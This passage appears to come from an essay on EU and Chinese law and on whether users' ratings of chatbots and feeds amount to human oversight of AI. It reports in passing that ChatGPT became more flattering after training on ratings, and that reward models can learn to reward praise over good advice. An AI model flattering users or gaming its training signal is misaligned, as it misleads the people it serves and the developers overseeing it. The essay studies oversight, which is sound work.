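On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to the search function, including risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits and access to data. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

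The designation does little to help users predict what a thumbs-down will do. Article 27 covers online platforms, which publish their users' material, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI might have to consider in its risk assessment whether training on ratings makes search answers more flattering. But that assessment is mainly for regulators and auditors, and users won't see it when they rate an answer.

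Article 38 could matter more because it covers very large search engines as well as platforms. If ChatGPT's search function counts as a recommender, OpenAI must offer a version without profiling. Whether it counts is unclear, because the DSA defines a recommender as something an "online platform" uses to suggest or prioritize information. If it does, the marathon runner in the earlier example could demand search results that ignore her training. ChatGPT's "Unpersonalized" temporary chats already offer something similar, but people have to start one each time. The Dutch ruling might not entitle them to a lasting choice, since the court based that requirement mainly on Articles 25 and 27, which apply only to platforms.

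### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to personal data in both feeds and chatbots. People can ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it corrected or erased. But the strongest rights to an explanation apply only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. When the law permits such a decision, Article 22 usually lets the person affected give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

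In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that the customer couldn't be relied on to pay. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

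For the customer, such an explanation might be that they would have got the contract with one unpaid bill instead of two. The same method would suit a feed well. X could tell a user that a post about cyclists came third because of their last three angry replies, and that it would otherwise have come fortieth. This would answer the questions about direction and size, at least for that post. The explanation would come after the event, but the user could apply it to their next reply, as long as X hadn't changed its weights again by then.

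This right may not cover feeds, though. Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities apply Article 22 to some recommenders, and Meta objected that this misapplies the article to "ordinary recommender system operations". Meta is probably right about recommending a single holiday video, since the effect is hardly comparable to being refused a contract. Its objection is weaker for a feed that determines who sees a job advertisement.

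### Which rules cover only high-risk AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to regulating feedback itself, but the relevant provisions don't cover ordinary feeds and chatbots. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go into use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the act calls feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool that kept learning from the careers of people it had recommended could keep reinforcing an early mistake. But Article 15 doesn't require developers to tell anyone what a particular correction will do.

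Article 14 requires that the people assigned to supervise a high-risk system can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. These supervisors usually work for the organization that uses the system, such as a bank. Under Article 86, if an organization relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

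The act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. A general chatbot isn't high-risk either, unless someone uses it for a listed purpose, such as sorting job applications. Article 50 does cover chatbots, and requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

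The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

### Deleting a tag in China

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 1, 2022, give users more detailed control. Article 17 requires companies to offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. They must also let people select or delete the tags used to recommend things to them. A tag is a label the system attaches to a person, such as "new parent" or "horror films".

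Article 38 of the DSA gives users only the right to opt out of profiling. A Dutch viewer who is tired of horror films but likes the rest of the feed has no legal right to remove just the horror. In China, the same viewer could delete the horror tag and keep everything else. They would also know more precisely what they had changed than someone who presses "Not interested" on YouTube.

But deleting a tag may not remove a taste for horror from the numbers that a recommender uses to represent a person. Article 17 doesn't require companies to tell people how much a tag matters, or prevent the system from adding the tag again after the next horror film. The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so people can adjust their feeds only within limits set by the state.

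### What people must be told in advance

The table shows which of the five questions each law helps with. Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act aren't in it because they give ordinary users no information.

| Law | What it covers | Questions it helps to answer | When people find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Feeds on online platforms | Direction and, roughly, how much | Beforehand, in general terms |
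| DSA, Article 38 | Recommenders on very large platforms and search engines | Whether they can escape the effect, by leaving profiling | At any time |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | Significant decisions made by software alone | Direction, how much, and whether they can contest the result | Partly beforehand, mostly afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems | Direction, in part | Afterwards |
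| China's rules, Article 17 | Recommenders | Direction, and whether they can undo it | At any time |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring a forecast. When a company collects data from someone for a significant automated decision, Article 13 requires it to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the "envisaged consequences" for them. A lender that decides by software alone would have to explain, before a customer applies, that missed payments may count against them. Nobody has to similarly warn people before they reply to a post or rate an answer.

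These laws also don't make companies explain how a signal affects other people. The GDPR refers to consequences for the person whose data it is. Someone who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up in early 2025 had no right to learn that ratings like theirs might make it more flattering to strangers. A company could still volunteer this information, and the earlier suggestion of a line beside X's reply box would be legal everywhere in the EU.

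### Whether an explanation is enough

Researchers on contestability argue that people need more than explanations to challenge a system. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban compare the GDPR's right to contest a decision with other dispute procedures. They point out that the GDPR leaves companies to work out most of the process. American law on credit card bills is much more specific. Cardholders know whom to write to, and if they dispute a charge in writing within 60 days, the card company must normally acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and must settle it within two billing cycles.

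Kars Alfrink and colleagues reached a similar view through work on design. In their 2023 framework, *Contestable AI by Design*, which draws on earlier research, explanation is one of five features that make a system open to challenge. The others are built-in safeguards, controls that let people intervene in decisions, a way to request human review, and tools that let users or outsiders examine the system.

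Allan Brooks's complaint to OpenAI and the Dutch case both support their claim. Brooks already understood what had gone wrong and had the transcripts to prove it, so an explanation of how ChatGPT works would have added little. He needed someone at OpenAI who had to read his report and make a decision about it. In the Dutch case, anyone could see that Instagram went back to the profiled feed, but nothing changed until a court threatened Meta with a penalty of €100,000 a day.

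Bits of Freedom won without the explanation it had asked for. It could prove that a setting reset itself by closing the app and opening it again, so it didn't need Meta's ranking criteria. But that works only for faults that people can see. Facebook users didn't know that the angry reaction had extra weight, so they had no reason to contest it. An explanation isn't enough for a successful challenge, and sometimes it isn't necessary, but people can hardly begin to contest a fault in the ranking or the training without one.

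Individual appeals suit credit decisions better than feeds. A person may apply for a loan a few times in a lifetime, and appealing a refusal is worth the trouble. A recommender makes thousands of small decisions about the same person every week, and nobody will appeal the position of a video. People need to be able to challenge the rules behind those decisions, such as how much weight a reply gets or whether a setting resets, and that usually takes an organization acting for many users at once.

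Such organizations have limited means. Zenger told Jahangir that Bits of Freedom had to find substantial funds quickly to pay its lawyers, and that it risked having to pay Meta's as well if it lost. After the first ruling, the court ordered Meta to pay €2,143.47 towards the group's costs. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, so an Instagram user in Belgium with the same complaint would have to wait for the Commission or find a group willing to bring a new case in a Belgian court.

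## Whether unpredictable feedback weakens human oversight

Dutch Instagram users could tell that Meta kept undoing their switch to a chronological feed because they knew what the switch should do. People who rate an answer from ChatGPT may influence later models, but they don't know what effect their rating will have. Whether that influence counts as oversight depends on what an overseer needs.

### Power, and the knowledge to use it

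*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight of a system. A person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. They need enough knowledge of the situation, including what each possible intervention would do. They also need the self-control to pay attention and act on their decisions, and they have to want to reduce the risks.

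The argument against unpredictable feedback starts from the premise that people oversee a system only if they can change what it does. Sterz and colleagues therefore exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The fake slider that only shuffled a Twitter feed was a pseudo-option, and so is a rating that a company collects and never uses.

An overseer must also know enough to use that power for a purpose. Facebook users who pressed "angry" to object to a post had plenty of power, but pressing it led Facebook to show the post to more people, and giving their reactions more weight would have spread it further.

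How much overseers need to know depends on the situation. Sterz and colleagues accept that overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they can achieve their aims. People can often manage without knowing exactly how large an effect their feedback will have. But if they can't predict the direction of the effect, they can do very little on purpose, so they influence the system without controlling it.

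Many people are in this position when they regenerate an answer or give a thumbs-down to one with several faults. The argument doesn't cover more specific feedback, such as typing "add the notice period".

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which draws on the debate about autonomous weapons, similarly argues that people can affect part of a system without controlling it. One of its conditions for control, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. The paper gives the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was reacting to the snow in most of the wolf photos.

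The thumbs-down on the lease summary meets this condition poorly because OpenAI would have received the same signal whatever the person's reason for pressing it. A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature of the answers people like, such as praise instead of good advice, much as the photo software learned to detect snow.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* applies this framework to assistants that would manage ordinary people's affairs.

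All this shows only that some users aren't overseers. To weaken oversight, their feedback must also mislead the actual overseers or replace a better safeguard.

### When a rating is worth giving

A small model shows how sure people need to be before feedback makes sense. Suppose a rating gains 1 point if it pushes a system the way the person wants, loses 1 if it pushes the other way, and costs 0.2 in effort. If p is the chance that it pushes the right way, its expected value is

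p − (1 − p) − 0.2 = (2p − 1) − 0.2

The expected gain is positive only if p is more than 0.6. A person who is 90% sure of the direction gains 0.6 on average, while one who is guessing loses 0.2. If p is only 0.1, the expected loss is 1, and the person would do better to press the opposite button.

Other assumptions give other thresholds:

| Assumption | A rating pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| As described | 60% |
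| Effort and lost privacy together cost 0.5 | 75% |
| A push the wrong way loses 3 points instead of 1 | 80% |
| The rating has only a fifth of the effect | Never |

Whether a rating is worth giving can depend on whom it affects. Going by the last row, most ratings seem pointless for the person giving them, because one click among millions hardly changes anything for that person. But a rating used in training can affect other people too. If it is worth only 0.00001 to each person but reaches a million of them, the total is 10, and someone who cares about strangers as much as themselves should then rate whenever p is above 0.51.

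The model assumes p is known, although people who never see the result of a rating can't learn how often they push the right way. It leaves out habit and the satisfaction of telling a chatbot that it got something wrong. It also considers each rating separately, although companies combine them.

### Are developers the real overseers?

Users may not need to predict what their feedback will do, because companies combine ratings from many users. A patient who reports a side effect doesn't have to know what the drug regulator will do with the report. On this view, users provide evidence to the developers, who oversee the system.

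The arithmetic supports the developers' position. According to the model, a thousand people who are each right 55% of the time shouldn't bother to rate, but if their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right about 99.9% of the time.

Much of the research on oversight also supports this objection. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that oversight doesn't arise incidentally and that organizations must assign and train people to do it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, require an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene. A user who taps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the bus has had no such preparation. The tracing condition doesn't require users to understand the system either, because it can be met by one designer who does.

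Developers wouldn't have to check each rating to keep control of a model. Wood (2025) argues that military personnel can keep control of autonomous weapons by setting limits in advance, even if they make no decision at the moment of attack. Developers could similarly set limits in advance on how far ratings may change a model.

But this works only if developers understand the evidence. Mistakes tend to cancel out only when they are independent. If a liking for flattery made each of the thousand people right only 45% of the time, the majority would almost always be wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI had the ratings and the power to change its model, but still didn't foresee the flattery.

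Dividing work between two groups can also leave nobody fully responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the tracing condition. The same could happen if engineers treated ratings as the users' verdict while users assumed that engineers were checking what the ratings did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers shouldn't make it unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do.

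Companies do ask users to oversee AI systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users, who get few means of doing it. Agents carry out tasks in many steps and often ask for approval along the way. People who face many requests in a row stop reading them closely. If developers then count the approvals as successes in training, they may get agents whose plans are easier to skim but no more likely to be right.

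Mitchell and colleagues infer the risk of careless approvals from other research and haven't measured it. If people do approve carelessly, their feedback will clearly weaken oversight, because it will mislead the developers as well.

The natural conclusion is that casual ratings should be treated as evidence rather than oversight. A company that treats them this way has to show that its own staff can predict what the ratings will do, and it can't cite the ratings as proof that users are in control.

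### One ballot among millions

Elections seem to show that people can have control without foreseeing the effects of their actions. Voters together can remove a government, even though a single ballot almost never decides a national election.

Voters do know which way their ballot will push the result, though, whereas an angry reaction on Facebook counted in favor of the post the user was objecting to. Voters also know whom the result will affect, when officials will count the votes and when the next election is due. Of the five questions, only "how much" is hard for them, and even then they know that each ballot in the same contest counts equally. The comparison with voting therefore supports telling people the direction of their feedback rather than leaving them to guess it.

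*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voting makes people's equality concrete and transparent, and that an AI system that inferred the collective will from their opinions could not do this. It cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's ideal of "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". Ratings fall well short of that ideal, because people who rate often can count for more than people who rarely do, and a company can change how it weights ratings without telling anyone.

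Under some voting rules, a person can get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and enough voters, this can happen under any rule that elects the candidate who would beat each of the others head to head whenever such a candidate exists. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to the control of AI, cites this result, known as the no-show paradox. But voting rules are public, so theorists can find their flaws and voters can demand different rules. Facebook's users could not do this while the weights were secret.

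Elections are also only part of democratic control. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) calls the comparison between elections and public input into AI "not incorrect" but incomplete, because people must also be able to raise problems together once a system is in use. Citizens can do this with governments through newspapers, courts and protests, but a person who presses thumbs-down can't see whether many others had the same complaint.

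### Will people still answer honestly?

Once people know what a signal does, they may use it to get what they want instead of saying what they think, as some TikTok users already try to do. Making feedback predictable could therefore give a company misleading data.

A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for learning from people who disagree are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost worthless to the group.

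Whether raters can gain by exaggerating depends on how the company combines their answers. Suppose three raters want responses of 100, 200 and 300 words. If the company takes the average, honest raters get 200 words, but the third can ask for 600 and raise the average to the 300 they wanted. If the company takes the middle request, the result is 200 words whether the third rater asks for 300 or 600, so exaggerating gains nothing. Rules of this kind, which Moulin studied in 1980, suit a single quantity for which each person has one favourite value. A chatbot's answers differ in many ways, so companies can't expect such a simple rule to cover everything.

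Keeping the effects of feedback secret doesn't guarantee honest feedback either, because people act on whatever they believe the effects are. Honest feedback can still mislead a company that misreads it, as happened when Facebook users sincerely pressed "angry" to complain.

### What a company can promise

The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set don't require anyone to predict exactly what feedback will do. No company could meet such a requirement for a system that learns from millions of people, because the effect of one rating also depends on later ratings from other people and on later training decisions.

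A middle position is that companies have a duty to tell people whom their feedback affects, which way it pushes the system and whether they can take it back, but not how large the effect will be. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes the related recommendation that interfaces should help users understand the limits of their control and notify them promptly when a system changes.

Scope and reversibility are the easiest to explain, because they depend largely on the company's own choices. The text beside a thumbs-down could read: "This may help train our models for everyone. It won't change this chat, and you can't withdraw it."

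It is harder for a company to promise which way feedback will change a model. It can promise to use a thumbs-down to make similar answers less likely, but it can't be sure which similarities the model will learn from. It could honestly state the change it intends and tell people later if the result was different.

The middle position goes too far in leaving out the size of the effect altogether. Someone deciding whether to share a conversation about an illness to improve a model should know if the rating will count for almost nothing. A rough figure for how much weight ratings carry would help, even if the effect of one click is unknown. Facebook had such a figure for its reactions and could have published it. The middle position also omits timing, which matters when a system has memory, because a remark to ChatGPT can affect an answer months later.

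People may not benefit from this information. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies in which explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. Those people had to judge whether the advice was correct, which is harder than choosing a button with its effect written beside it. Still, eBay's customers learned little from a clear privacy notice, so companies should test such labels before relying on them.

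### A casual user, a tutor and a radiologist

A company's obligations to people also depend on what it expects of them. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of the standing instructions behind chatbots, 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over those instructions. The most popular option, chosen by 20.2%, was to set the instructions according to their preferences without writing them from scratch. One participant, who didn't want to act as a developer, said they would "not feel confident on what my changes would do". Casual users like these haven't agreed to protect anyone else, so a short, accurate label is enough, and they should be free to ignore it.

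Paid raters need more information than the public because their job is to produce judgements for training. They should know what standard to apply and how the company intends to use their answers. But the case for withholding exact weights from them is also stronger, since there are fewer raters and each has more influence.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors with a similar task. For three months, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. For the first two months, the feedback changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. In week 9, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to get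 shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

One tutor mentioned noticing the change, but the group remained unsure whether its feedback mattered. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people intervene, see what happens and adjust. The tutors went through that loop only once. Faas and colleagues call the tutors' lack of a sense of impact "not an interface problem but an oversight problem", which a better interface can't fix by itself.

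The tutors also disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted themselves. One realized they had seen something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Tutors asked for a common standard, and Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set it. Even if the tutors could have predicted exactly what their feedback would do, they still wouldn't have known what to ask for. Eight people on one course are too few to show how common such inconsistency is, but any company that employs raters has to decide what counts as a good answer.

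A professional who is responsible for a decision needs to know the most about what their feedback will do. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist can overrule it for one patient and report patterns of errors to the people who maintain it. If the hospital also retrained the software on these corrections, a radiologist who overruled a warning because of a patient's medical history, which the software doesn't receive, could be training it to miss real bleeding in someone else.

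This radiologist needs answers to all five questions, including roughly how much a correction counts and when it takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act supports a similar conclusion for high-risk systems. Blaming the radiologist for the result would also be unfair if they lacked this knowledge. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one.

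Organizations may blame the supervisor anyway. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies assume that people can do the oversight they require, but Green found that most research contradicts this. Such policies can make a faulty system look safe and shift responsibility to staff with little power over it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken face match, the companies behind the software blamed the people who had used it. The police chief later blamed a poor investigation, despite having admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

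Baum and Laux likewise argue that a person who must approve every decision but does so without real judgement isn't overseeing anything. Feedback can also become oversight in name only. A hospital might cite its radiologists' corrections as a safeguard and decide it needs no other, without checking how those corrections affect the software. Unpredictable feedback is most dangerous in this case, because the hospital would be relying on protection it doesn't have.

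Green wants government agencies to produce evidence that oversight works, and to submit it for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether its overseers catch them. A hospital could similarly test its feedback by asking radiologists to predict what a batch of corrections will change, retraining a copy of the software on that batch, and comparing the results with their predictions. If the radiologists can't predict even the direction of the changes, the hospital shouldn't count their corrections as oversight of the software.
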